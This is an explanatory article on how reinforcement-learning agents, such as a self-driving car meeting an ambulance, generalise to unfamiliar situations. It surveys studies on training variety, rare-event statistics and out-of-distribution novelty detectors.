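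Widening the range of situations the agent knows about may be most of what a self-driving car needs, though, because people have written about nearly everything that turns up on a road, including ambulances, escaped cattle and traffic lights on trucks. The objection matters more for events that nobody has described, and researchers have to build special tests for those.

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is the best-known current example. It consists of small interactive games that the player has to work out while playing. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed the first time they played. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised edition of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July the foundation reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's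 Claude Opus 5.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports two scores for the model from the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game. The lower score is the one to compare with other models.

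These results make it hard to argue that pretrained models only repeat what they saw in training. Some of the rise in scores may still come from training data that covers more situations, because part of the test is public and developers can train on similar games. Reasoning also seems to matter more in such tests than in driving. Pretrained models that answer without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026 on the first ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles, whereas removing the reasoning hardly affected the driving models.

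An ARC-AGI-3 game and the ambulance crossing both require an agent to decide what matters in a scene it has never practised. But the game waits while the player thinks, and the player can learn from a bad move and try something else. For example, GPT-6 Astra can find out what an unfamiliar object does by bumping into it. The self-driving car has to respond correctly to the ambulance the first time, within a second or two.

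## Does more practice close the gap?

A car that gets only one attempt at the ambulance has to practise beforehand. Engineers can give it more practice by running it through the same 500 simulated crossings for longer, or by using 10,000 different crossings. Experiments with video games show that these two methods have very different effects.

### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) designed the platform game CoinRun to measure how the generalisation gap depends on the number of training levels. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle on the way kills the character. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so the researchers could make as many levels as they wanted and keep the test levels out of training.

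They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply. All nine practised for 256 million steps and then played new levels without any further learning. The researchers repeated the experiment five times. The better of their two networks completed these percentages of levels:

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
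| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The gap shrinks from almost 33 points to less than one, although every agent practised for the same time. An attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent with 100 levels must have played each of them more than 2,500 times on average. It had nearly perfected those levels but still failed a third of the new ones, a problem researchers call overfitting.

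The number of levels an agent needs depends on the task and the agent. In a set of random mazes, a gap of almost 12 points remained after training on 16,000 levels and disappeared at about 128,000. In CoinRun, the researchers' simpler network completed only 70.5 per cent of new levels after training on 500. Covering random parts of the picture during training improved results on new levels, as did making the agent take more random actions.

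A second team led by Cobbe then built Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that many researchers now use. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also improved scores on the training levels. The researchers think this is because a large set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for harder ones.

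The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where completing one level led to the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These experiments strongly support varied practice when the new situations come from the same generator as the practice ones. A car that has practised on enough generated crossings will probably handle the next one. But the experiments don't show how it would handle an ambulance if the generator never produced one.

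### From one intersection to another

Isele and Cosgun (2017), in *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, tested an agent on types of intersection it had not practised. Like our car, their agent decided when to wait and when to go. It gained 1 point for getting through, and lost 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each step. The five tasks were turning right, turning left and driving straight ahead across single lanes, plus two harder ones with several lanes.

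Researchers trained a separate network on each of five tasks for 25,000 rounds, then tested each network unchanged on the other four. Success rates on the unfamiliar tasks were consistently low, and no network beat the one trained for the task. But the three networks trained on single-lane tasks did fairly well on one another's tasks, and the network trained on the multi-lane left turn did much better on the other multi-lane task than any single-lane network did.

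A little practice on the new task helped. Networks that started with weights from another task almost always had an advantage over those that started from random weights. But they lost some skill at the original task, so an engineer who retrains the car for ambulances should check that it still handles ordinary crossings.

Isele and Cosgun also trained a network on about a minute of sensor recordings from a real car at a T-junction, during which some 20 vehicles drove past. On a second recording from the same junction, the network's performance levelled off at about 80 per cent, lower than on the training data.

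The study shows that long practice at one type of intersection doesn't replace practice at others. It doesn't rule out that varied practice could close the gap, because each network started with a single type of intersection and nobody trained one on a broad mixture.

### Comparing agents with random play

A small gap can hide poor scores on both sets of levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, adds the score that an agent gets by pressing buttons at random on the same levels. Keshari, an independent researcher, trained agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, and extended the training to 25 million steps in three of them. These are the average returns in those three games:

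| Game | Random play, new levels | Training levels, 8 million steps | Training levels, 25 million steps | New levels, 8 million steps | New levels, 25 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.7 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 18.4 | 27.9 |
| Fruitbot | −2.7 | 24.1 | 26.9 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

In starpilot, the agents did much better on new levels after the longer runs, even though the gap grew. In heist, almost all the skill gained from the longer runs applied only to levels the agents had already practised. They completed about 69 per cent of the training levels but only 30 per cent of the new ones, which is about what random play achieves.

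The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so Keshari doesn't attribute the differences to longer training alone. All these agents trained on only 200 levels, so the heist result fits the earlier finding that agents may need thousands. It doesn't show what training on 10,000 levels would have done.

A score can also depend on how the agent turns its network's output into an action. These networks give each action a probability. The agent can pick an action at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most probable one. If our car's network gave "go" 55 per cent and "wait" 45 per cent, the car would wait nearly half the time with the first method and never with the second.

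In the game miner, whether agents beat random play on new levels depended on how they chose their actions. Agents that sampled actions according to their learned probabilities scored 5.9, about five times the random-play score of 1.2. With the same networks and levels, agents that always took the most probable action scored 0.6, worse than random play. Keshari suggests that these agents may repeat the same failing moves, while agents that sometimes vary their actions eventually get out. He didn't isolate this cause, and in the game fruitbot, taking the most probable action worked better.

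A gap is hard to interpret on its own. In heist, after 8 million steps, Keshari's agents had a smaller gap when they took the most probable action (0.7 instead of 1.5), but only because they then did worse than random play on both sets of levels. These agents were fairly weak, and stronger ones may depend less on how they choose actions.

### Language models with almost no gap

For language models trained by reinforcement learning, a similar gap has almost disappeared. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions, mostly in mathematics, with a reward for each correct final answer. They trained one model on the official training questions and another on the test questions, then tested both on the test questions. The difference in their scores measures how much practising on the test itself helps.

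On the benchmark MATH, the larger of their two main models answered 74.0 per cent of the test questions correctly whether it had trained on the official questions or on the test questions, up from 68.8 per cent before training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two scores were 91.7 and 91.9 per cent. When the researchers instead trained the models to copy worked solutions, the score on MATH was 42.0 per cent after training on the official questions but 64.2 per cent after training on the test questions.

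Chen and colleagues think reinforcement learning only seems to have solved generalisation for these models because the test questions are too similar to the training questions. To check, they trained models on 2,000 problems that were close together in meaning, then tested them on problems increasingly distant in meaning from those. Training raised the larger model's score by 7.3 points on the closest problems but lowered it by 2.5 points on the most distant ones. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss corresponds to about two of them. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with a loss of 3.75 points.

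The researchers got a stronger result when they rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer applied, for example by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent. In the example they describe, the model used the ordinary rule instead of the new one.

The ambulance also changes a familiar rule, because green no longer means go. But unlike our car, the models in this study received the new rule in writing, and they often failed to follow it.

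### The zookeeper's map

More practice can also teach an agent a strategy that is best in training but poor elsewhere. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which leads it to the otters 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are, if it can read the map.

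Suppose finding the otters earns 10 points. In the training zoos, the robot gradually learns to read every map correctly. Following the map then earns 10 points and looking through windows earns 9.5 on average, so the robot learns to follow the map. In a new zoo, the map is drawn in an unfamiliar way. If the robot reads such maps correctly 80 per cent of the time, following the map earns 8 points on average, so it would do better to look through the windows.

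The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot hasn't fully learned to read it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat part of the situation in the new zoo as hidden, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They call it an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the robot's lack of experience.

It works like this. The agent's training leaves many possible environments open, and each has a probability given what the agent has experienced. At the start of an episode, chance picks one of these environments without telling the agent which. The agent then acts in it until the episode ends. A policy's score is its average return over all the possible environments:

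J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

Here π is the policy, M is a possible environment, D is the agent's training experience, P(M | D) is the probability of M given that experience, and J_M(π) is the policy's return in M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this score equals the policy's expected return in the new environment, provided the agent's starting probabilities were right. Ordinary training instead looks for the policy that does best in the training situations, as if no others were possible.

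A policy can be best in nearly every possible environment and still score very badly on average. Suppose always going on green earns 10 points per crossing in 98 of 100 equally likely towns, but causes a crash that scores −1,000 in the other two. The average is −10.2, the same as in the example where a silent ambulance came once in 50 approaches. If stopping always scores −1, a car that tossed a coin between going and stopping would average −5.6. The proof in the paper uses the same kind of example.

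### Guessing the same wrong answer

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses which of ten labels is correct. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained a Q-learning agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

The best policy on the training pictures is to give the correct label at once, so the agent had no need to learn what to do after a wrong guess. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out and lost 20 points.

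The researchers compared the original agent with two variants that did equally well in training. When its first answer was wrong, one variant guessed at random, losing about 9 points on average. The other tried its second choice, then its third and so on, so it could never lose more than 9 points. Both did better than the original agent on new pictures.

An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses shouldn't always choose the most likely label either. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. If one label has a 64 per cent chance and the other has 36 per cent, it should pick the first about 57 per cent of the time. This could help explain the result in miner, where agents that drew their actions at random did much better than agents that always took the most probable one.

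Our car can't use elimination, because a wrong guess at the crossing may cause a crash. It needs a way to get information before it commits to an action, like the zookeeper's windows.

### Slowing down to look

The car can slow down and look along the side road. Suppose a building hides that road, and p is the chance that an ambulance is about to come out. Going straight across earns 10 if the way is clear and −1,000 if it isn't. Slowing down delays the crossing by one step, so it earns 9 if the way is clear. If an ambulance is coming, the car sees it in time and stops, which costs 1 point. The average returns are:

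go: 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

look: 9 × (1 − p) − 1 × p

The two are equal when p is 1 in 1,000. Above that, looking is better.

In a simulator without ambulances, p is zero and looking loses a point every time. Early in training the car may slow down at some crossings by chance, but the longer it practises there, the more reliably it drives straight across. A car that knows whether an ambulance is coming should go or stop at once, without looking. Looking helps only if the car may be wrong, and practice in this simulator gives it no evidence that it may be.

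Making the car slow down at random isn't a good solution. If it slows down to look on one approach in 20, it will still drive in front of 19 out of 20 hidden ambulances, and it will lose time at crossings where it can already see everything. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same randomness everywhere can leave an agent hardly better than one that acts at random. The agent should vary its behaviour only where its experience doesn't show which action is best.

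### Training four policies on different levels

Ghosh and colleagues approximate this with a method called LEEP, which trains four policies together. Each policy learns from its own random sample of the training levels, with repeats allowed. If there are 200 levels and 200 draws, each sample misses about 37 per cent of the levels. Each policy therefore learns a slightly different version of the game.

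During training, each policy is rewarded on its own levels and penalised for differing from a combined policy. LEEP builds this combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling these numbers to add up to 1. This keeps an action available even if only one policy gives it a high probability. Suppose the policies give "go" 90, 90, 80 and 20 per cent, and "wait" the rest. The highest values are 90 for "go" and 80 for "wait", so the combined policy goes 53 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent under simple averaging.

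The researchers tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large gaps between training and test performance, using 200 training levels. LEEP clearly beat the standard method on new levels in maze, heist and dodgeball, matched it in bigfish, and had a smaller gap in all four games. With only 50 maze levels, the standard method got worse on new levels as training continued, until it did worse than the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Four separately trained policies without the penalty did better than the standard method in maze but not as well as LEEP, so the benefit didn't come only from having several policies.

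These results support the theory, since LEEP improved performance without any additional levels. But Ghosh and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, because four samples represent only a few of the possible environments. LEEP also can't teach an agent about something missing from the whole training set, such as an ambulance.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Engineers can add ambulances to the simulator, but they will still leave out other things. Even when they collect their practice from real roads, rare events may not turn up. If a situation has a chance of 1 in 100,000 at each crossing, the probability that a car misses it in 100,000 crossings is:

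(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

Suppose an ambulance crosses the car's path on a green light once in every 100,000 crossings, on average. A car that practises on 100,000 crossings has a 37 per cent chance of never meeting this event. It needs about 300,000 crossings for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. A simulator that can produce the event solves this easily, since a billion simulated crossings would include it about 10,000 times.

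A single rare situation matters little, but there may be thousands of them. One can estimate how often the next crossing will be of a type that has never come up before, even without knowing what those types are. The method is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next crossing is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of crossings)

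Suppose engineers sort a million recorded crossings into types and find 2,000 types that occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next crossing will be of a new type is 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 500. This works because if we removed a random crossing from the record, its type would be missing from the rest only if that type occurred once, which is true of 2,000 crossings in the million. The next crossing should have about the same chance of being a new type.

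A car that passes 50 traffic lights a day would meet a type it had never seen about once every ten days. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about 100 of these encounters a day.

Whether more driving solves the problem depends on how rare the unseen types of crossing are. If each had a chance of 1 in 100,000, a million crossings would almost certainly include nearly all of them. But suppose there are 100 types with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, 1,000 with 1 in a million, 10,000 with 1 in 10 million and 100,000 with 1 in 100 million. Each group then accounts for 0.1 per cent of crossings. After a million crossings, about 0.23 per cent of new crossings are still of an unseen type, and ten times as much driving reduces that only to about 0.13 per cent.

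The estimate assumes that future crossings come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so we can't use a million simulated crossings to estimate how many new situations the car will meet on real roads. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort the crossings. The ambulance crossing, for example, was familiar in the colour table but new in the finer one.

The car won't necessarily make a mistake when it meets a type of situation that was absent from training, such as a hot-air balloon over the crossing, and self-play or randomisation may have prepared it for some other unseen types. If 1 crossing in 500 is of an unseen type and the car handles 99 per cent of these correctly, it makes such a mistake once in 50,000 crossings, or about once in 1,000 days at 50 crossings a day. Supporters of varied practice therefore need to show only that it raises the share of unseen types the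 car handles correctly, not that training can include everything.

### What would settle the question

None of the game or intersection experiments measures that share for driving, but researchers could train separate cars on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million different crossings, giving each car the same total amount of practice and no emergency vehicles. They could then test each car on new ordinary crossings and, separately, on crossings with ambulances. If the results with ambulances improved along with the ordinary ones, variety alone would be preparing the car for something it had never met. If they stayed poor even as the cars came to handle new ordinary crossings as well as the ones they trained on, more practice of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

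Testing this requires a simulator in which researchers can remove one factor and leave the rest alone. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks made only of randomly generated levels limit the precision of such experiments, and they recommend combining random generation with factors the experimenter controls.

The researchers should also repeat the test with other events left out of the training, preferably chosen by people who didn't design it. An engineer who knows the test involves ambulances may unintentionally give the car exactly the practice it needs.

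The test would need to compare the trained cars with simple policies as well as with random play. A car that always stops never hits an ambulance, so the test must also count the time it loses at ordinary lights. A second set of cars could practise for longer on a fixed number of crossings, to separate the effect of longer practice from the effect of more variety.

A company could publish how many of every million crossings its cars meet on real roads are of a new type, and how many of those new crossings the cars handle correctly without help. If the number of new crossings fell, that would mean fewer new types were left for the cars to meet. If it stayed level while the number handled correctly rose, the cars would still be meeting new situations but handling more of them well.

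## Can an agent tell that a situation is new?

A car will sometimes meet a type of crossing that was missing from its training. If it could detect this in time, it could slow down or ask for help, even if its engineers had never thought of ambulances. Disagreement between four separately trained models is one possible warning sign. Researchers have developed several others, called novelty scores. Each turns the current scene into a single number, and the car raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

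### Five ways to score a scene

A classical score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a scene lies from the training average:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the scene, and μ is the average of such lists in training. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.

Suppose the car records the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle on the side road, where the light is red. In the simulator, these vehicles brake as they approach, so distant ones are fast and near ones are slow. Say the distances average 30 metres with a standard deviation of 15, the speeds average 8 metres a second with a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A vehicle moving at 14 metres a second scores about 3 if it is 45 metres away. An ambulance at the same speed scores about 31 if it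 is 15 metres away, because near vehicles are normally slow. But if the ambulance driver slows to 5 metres a second to check the crossing, the score drops to about 1, so the ambulance looks more ordinary than the first vehicle.

An average can mislead when the training scenes fall into groups. If every vehicle on the side road either stands still or moves at 12 metres a second, the average might be 6, a speed that never occurs. A vehicle moving at 6 would then get the lowest possible score. A density estimate avoids this by placing a small bump over every training scene and adding up the bumps:

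density(x) = (1 / (n × hᵈ)) × Σ K( (x − xᵢ) / h )

score = −log(density(x))

There are n training scenes, x₁ to xₙ, each described by d numbers. K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. The result is a smoothed version of counting visits, so, like counting, it misses the ambulance if the description leaves it out and flags nearly every scene as new if the description is too detailed.

Reconstruction error works directly on pictures. It uses an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then tries to redraw it. Engineers train it on ordinary scenes and use the squared difference between the picture and the redrawn version as the score:

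score = ‖x − redrawn(x)‖²

An autoencoder trained without images of flashing blue lights may redraw the ambulance as a plain white van. Suppose the lights cover 20 pixels and each is wrong by 0.5. Their squared errors add 20 × 0.25 = 5 to the novelty score. If drizzle makes all 10,000 pixels wrong by 0.05, it adds 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25, five times as much as the lights. A flexible autoencoder may also redraw the lights correctly, in which case they add nothing.

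A fourth score is the size of a world model's error when it predicts the next state, with ŝ′ as the prediction:

score = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

This works better for the ambulance, because the model has learned that vehicles brake for red lights. If they normally brake at 3 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second must start braking 37.5 metres before the stop line. If the ambulance keeps its speed at that point, the model's predictions start to be wrong 2.5 seconds before it reaches the line. Until then, the ambulance moves as the model predicts.

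Unpredictable events, such as leaves blowing across the road, also cause prediction errors. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that most methods of this kind learn models that make a single definite prediction, which can limit them in environments with randomness. Our car would keep flagging blowing leaves as new, however many it had met in training.

Random network distillation is partly a way round this problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduces it as a means of finding unfamiliar states for an agent to explore. It uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output for each picture is arbitrary but fixed. The second learns to copy those outputs on the pictures the agent meets. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the error as:

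score = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here f is the fixed network and f̂ is the copy. The copy should be accurate on familiar pictures and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the copy's error on new examples of a digit fell as it was trained on more examples of that digit.

The fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, so this score doesn't depend on predicting where a leaf will blow next. But harmless noise can still raise it. Raindrops on the lens form a slightly different pattern in every frame, and the copy may never have trained on anything close to the latest one. The score is also hard to interpret because it measures the distance between two networks' outputs, not the number of visits. And if training made the copy match the fixed network on every possible picture, the ambulance would score zero even though the car had never met one.

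### How researchers grade a detector

Researchers usually evaluate a novelty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a detector gives three ambulance crossings scores of 3, 7 and 9, and four ordinary crossings scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Pairing each ambulance crossing with each ordinary one makes twelve pairs. The first ambulance crossing scores higher than two of the ordinary ones, the second higher than three and the third higher than all four, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1.0, and one that assigns scores at random gets 0.5. A result below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give novel scenes lower scores than ordinary ones.

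The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors. But a car needs a threshold, so researchers often also report the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 per cent of the novel cases, then measure the share of ordinary cases it also flags.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft. A trained agent reads eight numbers, such as its position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights. They then disturbed 20 flights in each of nine ways, starting a third of the way into each 500-step run. Some disturbances changed only the recorded readings, while others changed the flight itself.

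This table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each disturbance. The last column shows how many steps passed before that detector raised an alarm at its preset threshold. A value of 334 means it never raised one.

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | recent patterns | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 |
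| Readings shuffled in time | recent patterns | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | recent patterns | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| All movements enlarged | prediction error | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
| Engine command stuck | density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | prediction error | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |
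| Readings out of date | prediction error | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | prediction error | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |

The "recent patterns" detector summarises the latest readings by features such as their average and spread, and it caught corrupted readings almost perfectly. The detectors did much worse when the readings were plausible and only the spacecraft's behaviour had changed, especially if the change was small. Prediction error reached an AUROC of 0.93 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.61 when movements were 15 per cent larger than normal.

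The long delays come largely from a cautious threshold. The prediction-error detector's threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of normal data, and many disturbed steps scored above the normal steps they were paired with but below the threshold. The recent-patterns detector had a slightly lower AUROC on enlarged movements, 0.90, but raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. A car that had to brake for an ambulance would be better off with the faster detector.

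Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing. Some scores rise towards the end of every flight, including normal ones. If researchers compare the end of a disturbed flight with its beginning, they may mistake this rise for a response to the disturbance. One detector got 0.90 in such a comparison but only 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared each disturbed step with the same step of a matching normal flight. A score for our car could similarly rise on the way into every crossing, and would then appear to detect ambulances if researchers only compared the crossing with the road before it.

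All these figures come from one spacecraft and one trained agent, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of their benchmark.

### When every reading looks normal

The same team extended the work to fifteen detectors and six simulated tasks, including walking robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout, and trained ten agents for each task. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) introduce a detector called ACTI, which takes the agent's action into account. One network predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and a second predicts the current state from the next one. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit, checks whether the result is unusual for that point in a run, and averages over the last 20 steps.

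The action matters because some faults appear only after a particular action. A car with worn brakes moves normally until it brakes. A detector that looks only at speed might not distinguish worn brakes from deliberately gentle braking.

ACTI reached the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the best prediction-error detector from earlier work. It also had the lowest false-alarm rate of the fifteen, 12.8 per cent at 95 per cent detection. But these averages cover only the four disturbances that the researchers could adjust reliably in all six tasks. Three of them corrupt the readings, and the fourth is the stuck command. The averages leave out the two hardest disturbances from the lunar-lander study.

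The researchers tested out-of-date readings and faults that depend on the agent's action separately, in tasks where they could control them. With out-of-date readings in the lunar lander, nine detectors, including distance from the average, density, reconstruction error and ensemble disagreement, scored between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than chance. Prediction error scored highest, at 0.73. When the fault depended on the action, no detector scored above 0.65 in a task where an agent swings a jointed arm upwards. On the same kind of fault in Breakout, ACTI scored 0.89 and distance from the average scored 0.42.

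Mittag and colleagues recommend dropping the backward network, because a version with only the forward prediction had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms slightly sooner. Including the action raised the average AUROC by only 0.010. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040 at a medium strength of disturbance, but increased the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Our car faces the same trade-off, since waiting for a few more frames makes an alarm more reliable but lets the ambulance get closer.

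### Are two statistics enough?

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, argue that detectors can be far simpler. An earlier method, DEXTER, computes 794 features from each short stretch of readings. DEEDEE computes only two from the last ten values of each reading. The first is their average. The second measures how closely the latest value resembles the earlier ones:

similarity = c × exp( −d / σ² )

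Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and c and σ are constants. The average changes when a reading shifts lastingly, and the similarity changes when the reading starts to fluctuate differently. Each reading has its own isolation forest, a program that scores how easily random cuts separate the new pair of numbers from the training pairs. DEEDEE averages these scores across all readings.

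DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. In 12 tests with noise that distorted the agent's observations, DEEDEE's AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in six and equal in one. When similar noise disturbed the environment itself, DEEDEE's AUROC was higher in 10 of 12 tests. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of disturbance affect an agent's readings in similar ways.

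DEEDEE did less well on an older set of 20 tests, where it beat DEXTER in three, tied in five and lost in twelve. In four of the five severe tests with a simulated robot arm, the prediction-error detector scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. Two statistics are evidently enough to detect some disturbances, but not all.

At our crossing, DEEDEE would have a more basic problem, because it examines each reading separately and only the combination of speed and red light is odd. An ambulance that drives through at a steady 14 metres a second is moving at a normal speed for the side road, where cars drive that fast on a green light. The side road's red light is normal too. An engineer could add a reading for "speed at a red light", but would then be choosing in advance which combination matters.

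### How much a fault resembles an ambulance

Most of these tests use faulty sensors or altered physics. Aljaafari and colleagues, like other researchers before them, call the changes to physics "semantic" anomalies, although these changes affect gravity or body mass, not what a scene means.

When the ambulance arrives, the car's camera and brakes work as usual, but green no longer means go. We can learn little about ambulances from the near-perfect results for noisy or missing readings, because an ambulance doesn't make the car's readings noisy.

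Some of the harder tests are closer to the ambulance case. An ambulance that doesn't slow down departs from the way scenes usually develop, as the enlarged movements do in the lunar lander. The shuffled readings are also similar in one respect, because each value is plausible and only the combination is wrong. But shuffling makes the values jump from step to step, whereas an ambulance moves as smoothly as any other vehicle. And if an ambulance waits behind the car with its siren on, its movements may not be unusual, which would leave the siren as the only clue.

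A disturbance in these tests usually lasts for hundreds of steps, while the ambulance may be in view for only two or three seconds. A detector that needs many steps to identify a disturbance reliably could do well in the lunar lander and still be too slow to help the car.

### What a detector can learn from ordinary scenes

A detector trains only on ordinary scenes, so it has no examples of what it must detect. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) examines whether any algorithm can succeed under this condition, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li et al., 2024) extends its answer.

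They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as we like to the best possible performance as the number of ordinary examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of ordinary and novel data under consideration.

An agent can't learn to detect new situations if it must do so for every possible combination of ordinary and new scenes, because the two may overlap. In the colour table, for example, a green crossing with an ambulance is the same state as an ordinary green crossing.

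Even if ordinary and novel scenes never overlap, an agent may be unable to tell them apart. If the car has recorded side-road speeds of 3, 5 and 9 metres a second, a speed of 7 might be ordinary but not yet recorded, or it might occur only with some dangerous kind of vehicle. More recordings make the gaps smaller, but a finite number always leaves some. If novel scenes can lie anywhere in those gaps, the agent can't tell from ordinary examples alone which scenes are novel.

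For detectors built from a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that when ordinary and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are so many possible pictures that the result offers little reassurance. A more useful positive result concerns novel images that differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. A street scene with an ambulance differs much less, since most of the picture is the same street.

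They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between ordinary and novel scenes isn't enough, even under a weaker definition of learnability that doesn't require knowing beforehand how many examples the detector will need. But detection is learnable if every novel scene is at least some minimum distance from every ordinary one. It is also learnable if there is no overlap and either the ordinary or the novel scenes are spread smoothly, without abrupt changes in how common they are.

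If novel scenes always lie at least some minimum distance from ordinary ones, a detector can accept any scene closer than that to a training scene and flag everything else. It will never accept a novel scene, and its false alarms become rarer as the training scenes cover more of the ordinary range. The episodic memory with a distance threshold worked in much the same way, so the result again depends on how heavily an engineer weights the ambulance when measuring distance.

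The theory therefore rules out a detector that catches every possible novelty without any assumption about how novel scenes differ from ordinary ones, but not one that catches ambulances. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and the usual tests satisfy such assumptions.

### Unusual scenes and wrong actions

Even a perfect novelty detector might be a poor guide to whether the car will choose badly. It would flag a harmless hot-air balloon over the crossing, but give no warning if the car were about to make a bad choice in a scene it had met thousands of times.

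*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes three kinds of traffic sign that a system built for European roads may fail to recognise. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the system was built for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but may appear in too few training pictures for the system to learn it. A third sign may appear in many training pictures, but the system may still not have learned it because of how the engineers set up the training. Comparing new signs with the training pictures could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the third, because the training pictures include many examples of it.

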